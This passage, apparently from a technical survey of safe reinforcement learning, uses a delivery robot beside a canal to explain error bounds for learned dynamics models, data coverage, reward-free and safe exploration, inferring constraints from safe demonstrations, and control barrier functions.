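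$$|\hat{p}_H - p_H| \le H\epsilon,$$

where $p_H$ is the real chance of entering an unsafe state within $H$ steps and $\hat{p}_H$ is the chance under the model.

Real errors can come close to this limit. Suppose the robot has a one in 1,000 chance of slipping into the canal at each step, and the model leaves this out. Then $\epsilon$ is 0.001. Over 100 steps, the model predicts no accidents, but the real chance of one is 9.5%, and the limit is 10%.

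Goodall and Belardinelli (2023), in *Approximate Model-Based Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, prove a result of this kind for a system that checks a policy by simulating it. They require the error to be small in every state, not only in the visited ones. They call this condition "quite strong" and suggest that a small error in the states relevant to safety may be enough. *RECREG* (2026) also requires a small error everywhere, at most the permitted total divided by $H$ for every state and action.

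With a good enough model, the checking itself is cheap. By Goodall and Belardinelli's formula, about 740 simulated trips are enough to estimate the risk to within 0.1 with 95% confidence. Getting such a model is the expensive part. For an environment with $S$ states and $A$ actions, they prove that the error in a state stays below $\epsilon$ with probability $1-\delta$ if the recordings contain at least

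$$\frac{S^2}{\epsilon^2} \log \frac{2AS}{\delta}$$

tries of each action that the policy is at all likely to take there. With 100 states, 4 actions, $\epsilon = 0.001$ and $\delta = 0.05$, this comes to almost 100 billion tries of each action. The number is sufficient rather than necessary, but it gives an idea of how demanding an error of 0.001 is when every state has to be learned separately.

The prediction also depends on the reward model, which has to identify the unsafe states that the dynamics model predicts. If the reward model misclassifies a share $\epsilon_R$ of the transitions the policy goes through, the chance of at least one misclassification in $H$ steps is at most $H\epsilon_R$, and the limit becomes $H(\epsilon + \epsilon_R)$. Better recordings reduce only $\epsilon$, so they can't make up for poor labels, which affect $\epsilon_R$, and better labels can't make up for poor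 recordings.

### Error on the data and error under the policy

Engineers cannot measure $\epsilon$ before deployment, because the agent has not yet visited the states in question. They can measure the model's average error on recordings that they kept out of its training, which will be written $\epsilon_D$ here. The *concentrability coefficient* links the two. *Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Data Coverage* (2025) defines it for a policy $\pi$ as

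$$C = \max_{s,a} \frac{\mu^\pi(s,a)}{\mu_D(s,a)},$$

where $\mu^\pi(s,a)$ is the share of its time that an agent following $\pi$ spends taking action $a$ in state $s$, and $\mu_D(s,a)$ is the share of the recorded data in which this happens. If $e(s,a)$ is the model's error for one state and action, the average error under the policy is

$$\sum_{s,a} \mu^\pi(s,a)\, e(s,a) = \sum_{s,a} \frac{\mu^\pi(s,a)}{\mu_D(s,a)}\, \mu_D(s,a)\, e(s,a) \le C \epsilon_D.$$

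The limit on the error in the predicted risk is then $HC\epsilon_D$.

With $H = 100$ and $\epsilon_D = 0.001$, the limit is 0.1 if the agent behaves exactly as in the recordings ($C = 1$), so a predicted risk of 2% means a real risk of at most 12%. If $C$ is 50, the limit is 5, which gives no information because two probabilities can never differ by more than 1. A single place can be enough to cause this, such as a narrow corner where the robot spends 5% of its time but which makes up only 0.1% of the recordings. To bring the limit back to 0.1, the error on the data would have to fall to 0.00002. Ross and Bagnell (2012) note in *Agnostic System Identification for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* that the part of the error due to limited data typically shrinks with the square root of the number of transitions, so a 50-fold reduction would take about 2,500 times as much data.

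If the recordings contain no accidents, $C$ is infinite for every policy that ever has one. Let $u(s,a)$ be the chance that action $a$ in state $s$ leads directly into an unsafe state. Replacing $e$ with $u$ in the derivation above shows that a policy's accident rate is at most $C$ times the rate in the recordings, so the recordings must contain accidents at no less than $1/C$ of the policy's rate. For example, if a reckless policy ends in the canal once every 100 steps and $C$ is 50, the recordings must average at least one accident per 5,000 steps.

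The risk of *entering* an unsafe state depends only on the steps up to entry, so the data need not cover what the robot does under water, and the model may be completely wrong about it. But the model must correctly predict the last step before entry, the turn at the edge that takes the robot into the canal. A table that learns each state separately cannot predict that step unless the data include it. A model that generalises may predict it from similar steps elsewhere, and the next section considers how much such a model can infer from safe behaviour alone.

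For a policy that stays safe, $C$ can be small even if the recordings contain no accident. According to *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a $C$ close to 1 for the best policy means that the data come from something like an expert, so imitating the expert may be enough. Theorists call a small $C$ for one policy, such as the best one, single-policy coverage. *A Tutorial* (2025) defines all-policy coverage as a small $C$ for every policy the agent might adopt.

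A planner generally needs more than single-policy coverage, because it compares good plans with bad ones. Ross and Bagnell analyse the case in which engineers record once, fit a model, and plan with it. Leaving out errors in the planning itself, they prove that

$$J(\hat{\pi}) \le J(\pi') + \frac{C_{\hat{\pi}} + C_{\pi'}}{2}\, G\, \epsilon_D,$$

where $J$ is the expected total cost of a policy, $\hat{\pi}$ is the planned policy, $\pi'$ is any policy to compare it with, and $G$ is a constant that depends on the discount and the range of costs. Good demonstrations keep $C_{\pi'}$ small when $\pi'$ is the demonstrator's policy. But $C_{\hat{\pi}}$ depends on a plan that does not exist yet. Ross and Bagnell expect it to be large in practice, because a model with little data about some region may badly underestimate the costs there, and the planner then heads for that region. Their example is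 a helicopter model fitted to an expert's flights along a desired path. The controller built from this model takes the helicopter into states where the model is bad, and flies poorly. They also construct cases in which the inequality becomes an equality, so no cleverer proof could remove the term.

Some model errors are more harmful than others. If the model wrongly predicts that a safe turn ends in the canal, the planner avoids the turn and loses some reward. But the planner may take a dangerous turn if the model wrongly predicts that it is safe.

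Ross and Bagnell's remedy is to keep collecting data. In each round, half of the new transitions come from a fixed exploration distribution and half from running the current policy, so their guarantee no longer depends on $C_{\hat{\pi}}$. This works well when crashes do little harm, but otherwise running a half-trained policy brings back the accidents that recording data in advance was meant to prevent. A later section covers the alternative of penalising plans that lead into unfamiliar states.

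### Where random actions lead

In some environments, random actions cover almost nothing. The standard example is a chain of states, which Liu and Brunskill use in *When Simple Exploration is Sample Efficient* (2018). In each state, one action advances to the next state and the other returns to the start. The probability of advancing 20 times in a row at random is $(1/2)^{20}$, so a 20-step run reaches the end of a 20-step chain about once in a million tries. Ten thousand such runs, the number Ha and Schmidhuber recorded for the racing game, would have less than a 1% chance of reaching the end even once. An agent that always advances gets there in 20 steps, and for this agent $C$ is about a million.

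Good data can exist for the chain, but random actions do not produce them. A dataset that contained each of the chain's 42 state-action pairs equally often would have a coefficient of at most 42 for every policy. *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls the best coefficient that any data distribution could achieve in an environment its *coverability*.

Hazards often create this structure. If an accident ends the recording, each hazard near the start makes later ones rarer in the data. Suppose the canal robot, driving at random, has a 50% chance of surviving each ten-metre stretch. It reaches a weir 200 metres away about once in a million runs. A trained robot that avoids the early hazards will reach the weir on its first trip, using a model whose training data included no weirs. Liu and Brunskill give the video game Montezuma's Revenge as an example of such a chain, since dying on a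 trap sends the player back to the start.

They also prove that random actions work if, for any two neighbouring states, each action that leads from one to the other has a counterpart that leads back with the same probability. A random walk then behaves like a walk on a network of two-way streets, and the time it needs to try every action in every state grows only polynomially with the size of the environment. Grid worlds, simple mazes of connected rooms and a simplified version of Pong meet this condition. Narrow doorways slow the walk down but do not make the time exponential. No action leads back from an irreparable accident, so the guarantee does not apply to environments that contain one.

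Benchmarks used in practice tend to be easier than the worst case. In *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023) built complete maps of 155 environments, including Atari games and grid worlds, some with tens of millions of states. For each action, they calculated the average total reward from taking it and then acting randomly. Always choosing the action with the highest average was optimal in 104 of the 155 environments. This was true of 80 of the 95 environments that PPO, a popular reinforcement learning algorithm, could solve. Their explanation is that the agent often needs to plan only a few steps ahead before random behaviour shows well enough what is valuable. They call the number of steps needed the *effective horizon*. *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments* (2023) finds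 the same pattern in many benchmarks with random outcomes.

This is encouraging for random recordings, with two reservations. First, Laidlaw and colleagues' algorithm chooses an action, commits to it and starts its next random trials from the state it has reached, so its later data come from states that good behaviour leads to. A single batch of random runs from the starting state lacks those data. Second, random play ranked actions correctly for the known rewards of the 104 environments, but this does not show that it would have revealed a rare danger that the reward did not reflect.

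### Recording before anyone has set a reward

Reward-free exploration, which chooses actions deliberately rather than at random, is the closest formal counterpart to recording data before knowing what it will be used for. In *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, the algorithm records trajectories of $H$ steps and then receives a reward function with values between 0 and 1 per step. It must then compute a policy whose total reward is within $\eta$ of the best possible, even if an adversary chooses the reward function.

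Some states are so hard to reach that no amount of effort produces enough data about them. Jin and colleagues therefore call a state *$\delta$-significant* at a given step if at least one policy reaches it with a probability of $\delta$ or more, and they ignore all other states. For the significant ones, they prove that the data cover every policy at once:

$$\max_{a,\pi} \frac{P^\pi_h(s,a)}{\mu_h(s,a)} \le 2SAH,$$

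where $P^\pi_h(s,a)$ is the chance that policy $\pi$ takes action $a$ in state $s$ at step $h$, and $\mu_h$ is the corresponding chance in the recordings. For the 20-step chain, the ratio is at most 1,680, compared with a million for random actions.

Ignoring the other states is fairly harmless. Jin and colleagues set $\delta$ to $\eta/(2SH^2)$, so any policy has a total chance of at most $\eta/(2H)$ of visiting the ignored states. The reward supplied later can also represent safety. If it is 1 for each step outside the unsafe states and a perfectly safe policy exists, the computed policy has a chance of at most $\eta$ of entering an unsafe state.

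Jin and colleagues show that collecting enough data for every possible reward takes about $S$ times as many trajectories as learning for one known reward. In *Improved Bounds for Reward-Agnostic and Reward-Free Exploration* (2026), Ridel and Cohen prove that any algorithm needs on the order of $H^3S^2A/\eta^2$ trajectories when the dynamics may change from step to step. An algorithm by Ménard and colleagues had already achieved this number in 2021, which settles the requirement up to constant factors. Fewer trajectories are needed if the reward comes from a limited class. Ridel and Cohen call this case reward-agnostic exploration and improve the known result for it. *Optimal Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives an optimal algorithm for $M$ different rewards.

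The table compares these results for a small task with 100 states, 4 actions, 10 steps and $\eta = 0.1$. It leaves out constants and all logarithms except $\log M$.

| Rewards that the data must serve | Number of trajectories | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Any reward (Jin and colleagues' algorithm, 2020) | $H^5S^2A/\eta^2 + H^7S^4A/\eta$ | $4 \times 10^{16}$ |
| Any reward (best possible) | $H^3S^2A/\eta^2$ | $4 \times 10^{9}$ |
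| One reward from a limited class (2026) | $H^3SA/\eta^2 + H^4S^2A/\eta$ | $4 \times 10^{9}$ |
| $M$ = 1,000 rewards (2026) | $H^3SA\log M/\eta^2$ | $3 \times 10^{8}$ |

Knowing the class of rewards doesn't reduce the number of trajectories needed in this example, because the second term dominates until $\eta$ becomes much smaller. *Optimal Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* has no such term, and leaves open whether it can be avoided in the reward-agnostic setting. These figures are for the hardest environments of the given size, and ordinary tasks should need far fewer trajectories, but four billion is still a lot for a robot with only 100 possible positions and ten steps per trajectory.

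### Keeping the recording itself safe

In reward-free exploration, the agent seeks out unsafe states along with the rest, so Huang, Yang and Liang add a safety limit in *Safe Exploration Incurs Nearly No Additional Sample Complexity for Reward-free RL* (2022). An agent with no prior knowledge could not stay within this limit, so they assume that the agent knows a cost function and has a baseline policy, such as an existing controller, whose expected cost per run is below the limit by some margin.

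Their algorithm starts with the baseline. It uses the data collected so far to estimate how unsafe other policies are, adds an allowance for uncertainty, and admits those whose total stays within the safety limit. It then runs the admitted policy for which the model's estimates are most uncertain, updates the model, and repeats. It stops when the model is accurate enough to plan for any reward chosen later, even under a new safety limit. Apart from factors that depend on the margins, the number of trajectories it needs matches the best results without a safety limit.

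The limit applies to the *expected* cost of a run, so collecting data about danger this way can still involve accidents, at a permitted rate. Suppose an accident has a cost of 1, the limit is 0.05, and the baseline never has an accident. In up to 10% of its runs, the agent may then follow a policy that ends in the canal half of the time, as long as it follows the baseline in the rest. Huang and colleagues' proof uses such mixtures to show that the data cover policies that would break the limit on their own.

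Tightening the limit does not remove them. Write $b$ for the limit and $g$ for the baseline's margin, and suppose that some policy has no cost at all. If the data have to serve any later reward but no new safety limit, the number of runs is at most on the order of

$$\frac{HS^2A}{b^2}\left(\frac{1}{\eta^2} + \frac{1}{g^2}\right).$$

The margin cannot be larger than the limit. When both are small compared with $\eta$, dividing them by ten multiplies the number of runs by 10,000. The guarantee then allows a tenth as many accidents per run but a thousand times as many in total. The method suits tasks where some accidents are tolerable but should be kept few, and offers little where a single accident is unacceptable.

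More recent methods try to avoid accidents throughout by keeping to behaviour that the model can confidently predict is safe. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, start with a conservative policy, which may come from recorded data or an imperfect simulator. At each step the agent adds the cost so far to a pessimistic estimate of the cost of taking its chosen action and then following the conservative policy. If the total would exceed the budget, it switches to the conservative policy immediately. The agent learns new behaviour in simulated runs that end wherever the real robot would have switched, which encourages it to find policies that do not trigger the switch. The budget again limits expected cost, and Wendl and colleagues prove that the agent keeps to it in every episode with high probability. They also tested the method on physical hardware.

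*Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (2025) describes which safe regions this kind of caution leaves unexplored. Its agent carries out a plan only if, under every version of the dynamics that fits the data so far, the plan is safe and ends in a known safe set. This set grows as the agent learns, but the agent cannot discover a safe region if every way of reaching it might be unsafe. If the canal robot cannot rule out that a footbridge is slippery, it never crosses, and its recordings contain nothing from the other bank. They will also contain little data from near the edge, where the agent most needs it if it is later to plan without this safeguard.

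### Adding people's judgements

Reward-free exploration assumes that someone can eventually write down the reward. In *Provable Reward-Agnostic Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023) replace the written reward with human comparisons of trajectories. Their algorithm first explores to learn a dynamics model. It uses the model to choose pairs of policies whose trajectories should differ most in ways that earlier pairs did not, then runs those policies in the real environment. People say which trajectory in each pair they prefer, and the algorithm fits a reward to their answers and computes a policy.

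They assume that the reward is linear, meaning that it is a weighted sum of $d$ known features of the state and action, such as speed and distance from the edge. The weights are unknown. The probability that a person prefers one trajectory to another follows the formula that Christiano and colleagues used.

The theorem keeps three of the four coverage requirements apart. The model of the starting states must be accurate. The dynamics model must have an average error of at most $\epsilon$ under every policy in the class being considered. And the compared trajectories must cover the feature space, which takes on the order of

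$$\frac{\kappa^2 d^2}{\eta^2}$$

comparisons, leaving out the horizon and some other factors. The number of states does not appear, so in a large environment the need for recordings can grow enormously while the need for human answers stays the same. This supports the division of labour in ReQueST, where cheap recordings teach the dynamics and scarce labels teach only the reward. The fourth requirement disappears because Zhan and colleagues assume that the agent will start from the same distribution as in training. Reddy and colleagues do not.

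The dynamics model must be very accurate. For 100 steps, $\epsilon$ must be at least 600,000 times smaller than $\eta$, even with a single feature and all other constants set to 1.

The factor $\kappa$ is a particular problem for safety. Zhan and colleagues define it as $2 + e^{2r} + e^{-2r}$, where $r$ is the largest total reward that a trajectory can have. If $r$ is 1, $\kappa^2$ is about 91. If $r$ is 5, it is about 485 million. It grows this fast because a lopsided comparison gives little information. In this model, if an accident lowers a clip's reward by 5, a person chooses that clip only about once in 150 comparisons. Nearly every answer is then the same, so it takes a great many answers to tell whether the accident is worth −5 or −8. Zhan and colleagues reduce the problem by having people compare single actions, assuming ideal behaviour afterwards. The exponent then depends on how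 much reward one wrong action can lose, which is usually little because a good policy can recover from most mistakes. The loss is large for an action that nobody can undo, such as driving into the canal.

These are worst-case figures, and less data is needed in practice. Christiano and colleagues, for example, used 900 comparisons to teach a backflip. An agent also does not need to know exactly how bad an accident is to avoid it. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour, 2025) also gives guarantees for an algorithm that selects informative comparisons in batches, so several people can answer at once. In the paper's experiments, the algorithm needed few comparisons to compete with agents that received the true reward.

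The coverage required also depends on the form of the labels. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) distinguishes coverage of individual steps from coverage of whole trajectories and notes that their coefficients can differ exponentially. Suppose an agent chooses between two actions 20 times, and its choices do not affect which state comes next. Random data contain each step of an always-left policy half as often as the policy itself takes it, so the coefficient for steps is 2. But they contain the policy's full trajectory only about once in a million runs. Labels for individual steps, like those in ReQueST, usually require the data to cover only individual steps.

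In Zhan and colleagues' method, people compare trajectories that the agent has actually carried out, and the algorithm prioritises pairs that differ strongly. If one of the features is distance from the edge, that selection rule strongly favours sending the robot there. ReQueST would show the person an imagined trajectory instead. None of the theorems above fully covers that case, because they do not deal with people labelling images that may be inaccurate.

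### Assumptions that camera images break

Most of these guarantees depend on the number of states, which makes them impractical for images. If each of the 32 numbers in the racing game's latent code could take only ten values, there would be $10^{32}$ possible codes, and reward-free exploration would need a number of trajectories proportional to the square of that number. Ross and Bagnell find that uniform data are often the best choice when engineers record data only once, but the coefficients are then on the order of $S \times A$, which also grows with the number of states.

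Linear features avoid the counting, but *A Tutorial* explains that the data must then vary in every direction of the feature space. If the data lie close to a line, the model learns nothing about the direction across it. Recordings of careful driving along the middle of a canal path have this fault because they vary by hundreds of metres along the path but by only a few centimetres across it, the direction in which the water lies. The theorem also requires the reward to be a weighted sum of the features. Engineers can supply such features for a robot with a position sensor, but an autoencoder learns its codes by reconstructing images, which doesn't ensure that danger is a weighted sum of them.

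The version of Huang and colleagues' algorithm that learns its own features requires a finite list of candidate models that includes the true one, and no one can guarantee this for a neural network trained on video. Ross and Bagnell allow the true model to be missing, but then some error remains however much data the engineers collect, and $C$ still multiplies it.

Wendl and colleagues handle continuous states by assuming that the dynamics and costs change smoothly, no faster than a known rate, and that the model's uncertainty estimates are reliable everywhere. Smoothness is a reasonable assumption for a robot on open ground, but less so at the canal's edge, where a difference of one centimetre can determine whether the robot stays on the path or falls.

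A safe starting policy is the most realistic of these assumptions, since a person with a remote control can often provide one. But safe exploration methods also need a cost function that defines what the agent should avoid while it records. In Reddy and colleagues' setting, the agent has no such function until a person has labelled the queries, and the queries come from the recordings. Engineers could start with a crude substitute, such as a rule to keep half a metre from the edge, and refine it later with the person's labels, but the initial rule would protect only against dangers that somebody had anticipated.

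$C$ ignores generalisation, which is the remaining issue for image-based tasks. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) discusses weaker definitions of coverage that compare the model's error under the policy with its error on the data, rather than how often each state occurs. If the canal path has the same paving for 500 metres and the recordings come from the first 100, $C$ is infinite for a robot that drives the whole length. The ratio of errors may still be close to 1, because the model has learned how the robot moves on that paving. These definitions are therefore much closer to how neural networks succeed in practice. However, measuring the ratio requires real transitions from the places that the recordings left out. Engineers can easily collect these on the other 400 metres of path, but collecting the transition over the edge would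 require driving the robot into the canal.

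## What safe demonstrations reveal without labels of danger

Recordings of careful driving contain no accidents, but they show what competent drivers chose to avoid. If a system could infer dangers from these choices, people would not have to label imagined accidents. Researchers call this inference *inverse constraint learning*, by analogy with inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from behaviour.

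People leave most places unvisited for reasons unrelated to danger. Suppose that in a year of recordings the canal robot never enters the water and never goes behind the depot's bins. The water would destroy it, while behind the bins there is simply nothing to deliver, but the recordings don't show this difference. They fit a rule that forbids only the water and also a rule that forbids every unvisited place. Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the second rule fits best. An algorithm that may forbid any set of states and actions, and picks the set that makes the demonstrations most probable, always forbids everything the demonstrators did not do. A robot with this rule could never take a new route to a new address. To do better, an algorithm needs some further assumption about the demonstrators, their tasks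 or the form of the danger.

### A shorter route that nobody took

In *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*, Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018) assume that the demonstrator minimises a known cost, such as distance travelled, and that the dynamics are known. If a driver takes the robot 120 metres over a footbridge to reach a house 30 metres away across the water, something must be wrong with the direct route. More generally, any trajectory with the same start and goal as an optimal demonstration but a lower cost must break some unknown constraint, because otherwise the demonstrator would have chosen it.

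The absence of the direct route from the demonstrations suggests that it is unsafe only if the dynamics model predicts that the robot could take it. A model that wrongly predicts that the robot can roll across water meets this condition, though it is dangerous to use for planning.

The algorithm divides the map into cells and gives each a value of 0 for safe or 1 for unsafe. Every cell on a demonstrated route must be 0. The algorithm then samples more efficient routes and requires each to contain at least one cell with the value 1. To test a particular cell, it sets that cell to 0 and checks whether any assignment of values to the other cells still meets all the requirements. If none does, the cell must be unsafe.

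If a better route than the demonstrated one crosses 20 unvisited cells, it is weak evidence about which cell is unsafe, since any of the 20 could be. The algorithm therefore also changes a short piece of a demonstration and keeps the rest fixed. If the changed route is better than the original and crosses only one unvisited cell, that cell must be unsafe.

Chou and colleagues tested how much safe demonstrations reveal about the unsafe cells in a 5 by 5 grid, which has about 34 million possible unsafe sets. Four demonstrations around a U-shaped obstacle reduced these to 256 when the algorithm used only the fact that visited cells are safe. Three sets remained when it also used the fact that any lower-cost route the demonstrator could have taken must cross an unsafe cell. More demonstrations could not have separated these three, because no task has a lower-cost route through only one of the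 two cells still in doubt.

If the robot moves at most $\Delta x$ per step, the algorithm can prove a state unsafe only if it lies within $\Delta x$ of the unsafe region's border. To single out one state, every other state on the better route has to be safe, so the state must be one step from safe ground. For a robot that moves 10 centimetres per step, the algorithm can identify only the outer 10 centimetres of the canal. Knowing that strip would be enough, because the robot cannot reach deeper water without landing in it first.

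In practice the algorithm learns only parts of the strip. When the cost is distance, a straight stretch of a demonstration provides no evidence, because no route is shorter. Chou and colleagues could not identify unsafe cells along the long straight edges of their obstacle, and a canal's edges are mostly long and straight. A hundred recorded trips along the path would reveal the water only at bends, where cutting the corner would have saved distance. Real drivers are also not perfectly efficient. If a trip may be up to 25% longer than the best safe route, a 120-metre demonstration proves only that routes shorter than 96 metres are unsafe.

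Scobee and Sastry replace the proof with a probability. They assume that demonstrators choose a trajectory $\xi$ with a probability proportional to $e^{R(\xi)}$, where $R(\xi)$ is its known total reward, so better trajectories are more common but not certain. Forbidding a set of states removes the trajectories that pass through it and makes the remaining ones more probable. If a share $p$ of trips would have passed through the set had it been allowed, forbidding it multiplies the likelihood of $N$ demonstrations that avoid it by

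$$\left(\frac{1}{1-p}\right)^{N}.$$

Suppose that 30% of delivery trips ($p = 0.3$) would have cut across a corner of the canal if it were solid ground. If none of 20 demonstrations crosses that corner, forbidding it makes the demonstrations about 1,250 times as likely. If only 0.1% of trips would have gone behind the bins, forbidding that place makes them 2% more likely. An unvisited place is therefore strong evidence of danger only if the demonstrators had a reason to go there. The algorithm adds the constraint with the largest $p$, recalculates, and repeats until the next constraint would improve the fit by less than a chosen threshold.

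On a 9-by-9 grid, Scobee and Sastry's algorithm found most of the true constraints from 100 demonstrations. It missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left, because an agent with a goal on the right would rarely make that move even if it were allowed. With fewer than ten demonstrations and a low threshold, it added many false constraints. Scobee and Sastry also recorded 16 volunteers walking around an obstacle on a floor divided into one-foot squares. The algorithm detected the obstacle but missed some of its squares and marked three free squares as forbidden.

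For that experiment, the researchers first learned the reward from people who crossed the same floor without the obstacle. Nobody can record deliveries from before the canal existed, so engineers would have to assume a reward for them, and a wrong assumption leads to wrong constraints. If drivers keep to one side of the path because it is shaded, an algorithm whose reward includes only distance may classify the sunny side as dangerous. Mistakes in the demonstrations cause the opposite error, because the algorithm can forbid a state only if no demonstration passes through it. One recorded fall into the canal would make that spot permissible.

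*A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes this probabilistic approach as one of the most studied for deterministic environments. *Discretizing Dynamics for Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference* (2021) applies it to continuous systems, such as a pendulum, by approximating them with a table of states. The formula is only approximate when outcomes are random, as they are for a robot on wet stone.

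### Many tasks that share one danger

Evidence from one task covers only the places useful for that task. *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (Kim, Swamy and colleagues, 2023) therefore combines demonstrations of several tasks. In its kitchen example, a robot should not break plates whether it is making a sandwich or clearing the table. The paper assumes that the reward for each task is known and that the dynamics and the constraint are the same across tasks.

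The algorithm alternates between two steps. It trains a policy for each task to earn as much reward as the current constraint allows. Then it looks for the constraint $c$ that penalises these policies most compared with the experts:

$$\max_{c} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \big[ J(\pi_k, c) - J(\pi^E_k, c) \big],$$

where $J(\pi, c)$ is the total penalty that a policy collects under $c$, $\pi_k$ is the trained policy for task $k$, and $\pi^E_k$ is the expert's. If the trained policy for delivering parcels crosses the water and the experts never do, the next constraint will penalise the water.

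With a single task, this can still end up forbidding every state that the demonstrations don't visit. Training usually includes some randomness, so the trained policy occasionally strays behind the bins. The expert never goes there, so the constraint can penalise that place without penalising the expert. If another task is to empty the bins, its demonstrations show that the place is safe.

Kim and colleagues tested the method with a simulated four-legged robot in a maze, using ten tasks with different starts and goals. A constraint learned from one task contained false walls that would have blocked more than half of the tasks. Learning ten separate constraints and combining them did not help. A single constraint learned from all ten tasks together roughly matched the real walls.

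Identifying a constraint exactly takes many more tasks. Kim and colleagues prove that it is possible with as many distinct expert policies as there are pairs of states and actions, which would be 400 for an environment with 100 states and 4 actions. Each expert must also be one that could have earned more reward by breaking the constraint. They consider these conditions too demanding and prove a weaker guarantee for tasks drawn at random from a fixed distribution. The number of tasks needed then grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidate constraints, and the trained policies are, on average, almost as safe as the experts on new tasks from the same distribution.

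That average can hide the most dangerous task. If one delivery in 1,000 goes to a houseboat, the training tasks will probably not include such a delivery, and the average will hardly change even if the robot drives into the canal on every such trip.

The method also finds dangers by training policies that run into them, so it needs a simulator. In the maze experiment, the robot could walk through the walls and received only a numerical penalty. Inference from demonstrations can replace the labels, but the method still needs a dynamics model that covers reckless actions.

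### Mixtures of safe behaviour

Drivers have different destinations and habits, so nobody knows the exact reward each one is pursuing. *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (Lindner, Chen and colleagues, 2023) does not require these rewards. It assumes instead that each unknown cost is a weighted sum of known features, and that every demonstrated policy keeps its expected total cost within the limits.

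Let $f(\pi)$ be the list of expected feature totals for a policy $\pi$, with later steps discounted. A constraint then has the form $\phi \cdot f(\pi) \le b$, where the weights $\phi$ and the limit $b$ are unknown. If two policies satisfy it, so does any policy whose totals are a weighted average of theirs, for any $\lambda$ between 0 and 1:

$$\phi \cdot \big(\lambda f(\pi_1) + (1-\lambda) f(\pi_2)\big) = \lambda\, \phi \cdot f(\pi_1) + (1-\lambda)\, \phi \cdot f(\pi_2) \le b.$$

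The set of all such averages is the *convex hull* of the demonstrations. A standard algorithm can search the hull for the best policy for a new task. Lindner and colleagues prove that no larger set is guaranteed to be safe, because for any policy outside the hull, some constraints would permit all the demonstrations but forbid that policy.

Suppose one driver's trips take the robot along the water for 10 seconds and over cobbles for 200, and another driver's take it along the water for 40 seconds and over cobbles for 50. A policy that spends 25 seconds along the water and 125 over cobbles is in the hull. A policy that spends 5 seconds along the water and 40 over cobbles is probably safer, but it is outside the hull because the method does not assume that less time in either place is better.

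Kim and colleagues object that this confines the agent to replaying what experts have done, so it may perform very badly on a new task. A driving-simulator test by Lindner and colleagues partly addresses this objection. They learned constraints from cars turning left and right at an intersection, then rewarded the agent for going straight. The agent stayed safe, and with about 200 demonstrations it also performed well. With fewer demonstrations, the optimiser sometimes found no policy inside the hull, and the car stood still before the intersection. But driving straight has much in common with turning, and the agent would stand still more often on a task less similar to the demonstrations.

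The choice of features is a more serious problem when the dangers are unknown. The features in the driving test included indicators for crashing and for leaving the street, so somebody had already identified these dangers, and the demonstrations only had to show how much of each was acceptable. Without such an indicator, a feature's average may not reveal an accident. Suppose the only feature is distance from the canal's edge, counted as negative in the water. A robot that always stays 1 metre from the edge then has the same average as one that spends 99% of its time 1.02 metres away and the other 1% in the water, a metre beyond the edge.

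Estimating the averages also takes a lot of data, because each demonstration in this theory is a whole policy. With 10 features, 3 constraints, 200 demonstrated policies and a discount of 0.9, the theorem guarantees that about 47,000 trajectories from each policy are enough to keep the excess over any cost limit below 0.1 with 95% confidence, though fewer may be enough.

*Learning Safety Constraints From Demonstration Using One-Class Decision Trees* (2023) reports that the convex hull was unsuitable for the environments it tested. It instead describes the safe set with a decision tree that uses only the most informative features, and it learns the constraints without a simulator or knowledge of the demonstrator's goal. The tree gives rules such as "stay more than 40 centimetres from the edge", so a person can read them and correct any errors they spot.

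### Barrier functions and dense demonstrations

A robot can be on permitted ground and still be moving too fast to remain there. Control engineers handle this with a *control barrier function* $h$, which is positive inside the region they want to certify, zero on its border and negative outside. At every state in the region, the robot must have at least one action that satisfies

$$\frac{dh}{dt} \ge -\alpha(h),$$

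where $\alpha$ is an increasing function with $\alpha(0) = 0$. If $\alpha(h) = h$, then $h$ can shrink no faster than $e^{-t}$, so a robot that starts with a positive $h$ and always takes such an action never reaches zero. Take a robot that can change its speed instantly, and let $h$ be its distance in metres from a line drawn half a metre from the canal. At 1.5 metres from the line it may approach at up to 1.5 metres per second, and at 10 centimetres only at 0.1 metres per second.

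*Learning Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations* (Robey, Hu and colleagues, 2020) presents an algorithm that learns such a function for systems with known dynamics. The algorithm requires $h$ to be at least some margin $\gamma$ at demonstrated states, except those near the edge of the data, where it leaves a buffer. The expert's recorded action must satisfy the inequality above with some room to spare. The algorithm also surrounds the demonstrations with a layer of artificial samples and requires $h$ to be negative there.

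These conditions apply only at the samples, but the robot will spend nearly all its time between them. The guarantee extends to those states if the samples form an *ε-net* of the region, meaning that every point in it is within a distance $\varepsilon$ of a sample, and if $h$ does not change too quickly. The *Lipschitz constant* $L$ is a limit on how fast it changes: moving a distance $r$ changes $h$ by at most $Lr$. For a point $x$ whose nearest sample is $x_i$,

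$$h(x) \ge h(x_i) - L\,\|x - x_i\| \ge \gamma - L\varepsilon,$$

which is at least zero if $\gamma \ge L\varepsilon$. In a two-dimensional test, Robey and colleagues used a margin of 0.1 and samples with an $\varepsilon$ of about 0.017, so $L$ could be as large as 6. The inequality on $dh/dt$ needs a condition of the same form. Its margin was only 0.01, so the quantity that has to stay positive there could change at a rate of at most 0.6.

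Engineers cannot simply choose a larger margin $\gamma$, because $h$ has to fall from $\gamma$ at the demonstrations to a negative value in the surrounding layer, and a larger drop over the same distance means a larger $L$. They can widen the buffer, which makes the certified region smaller, or collect more samples.

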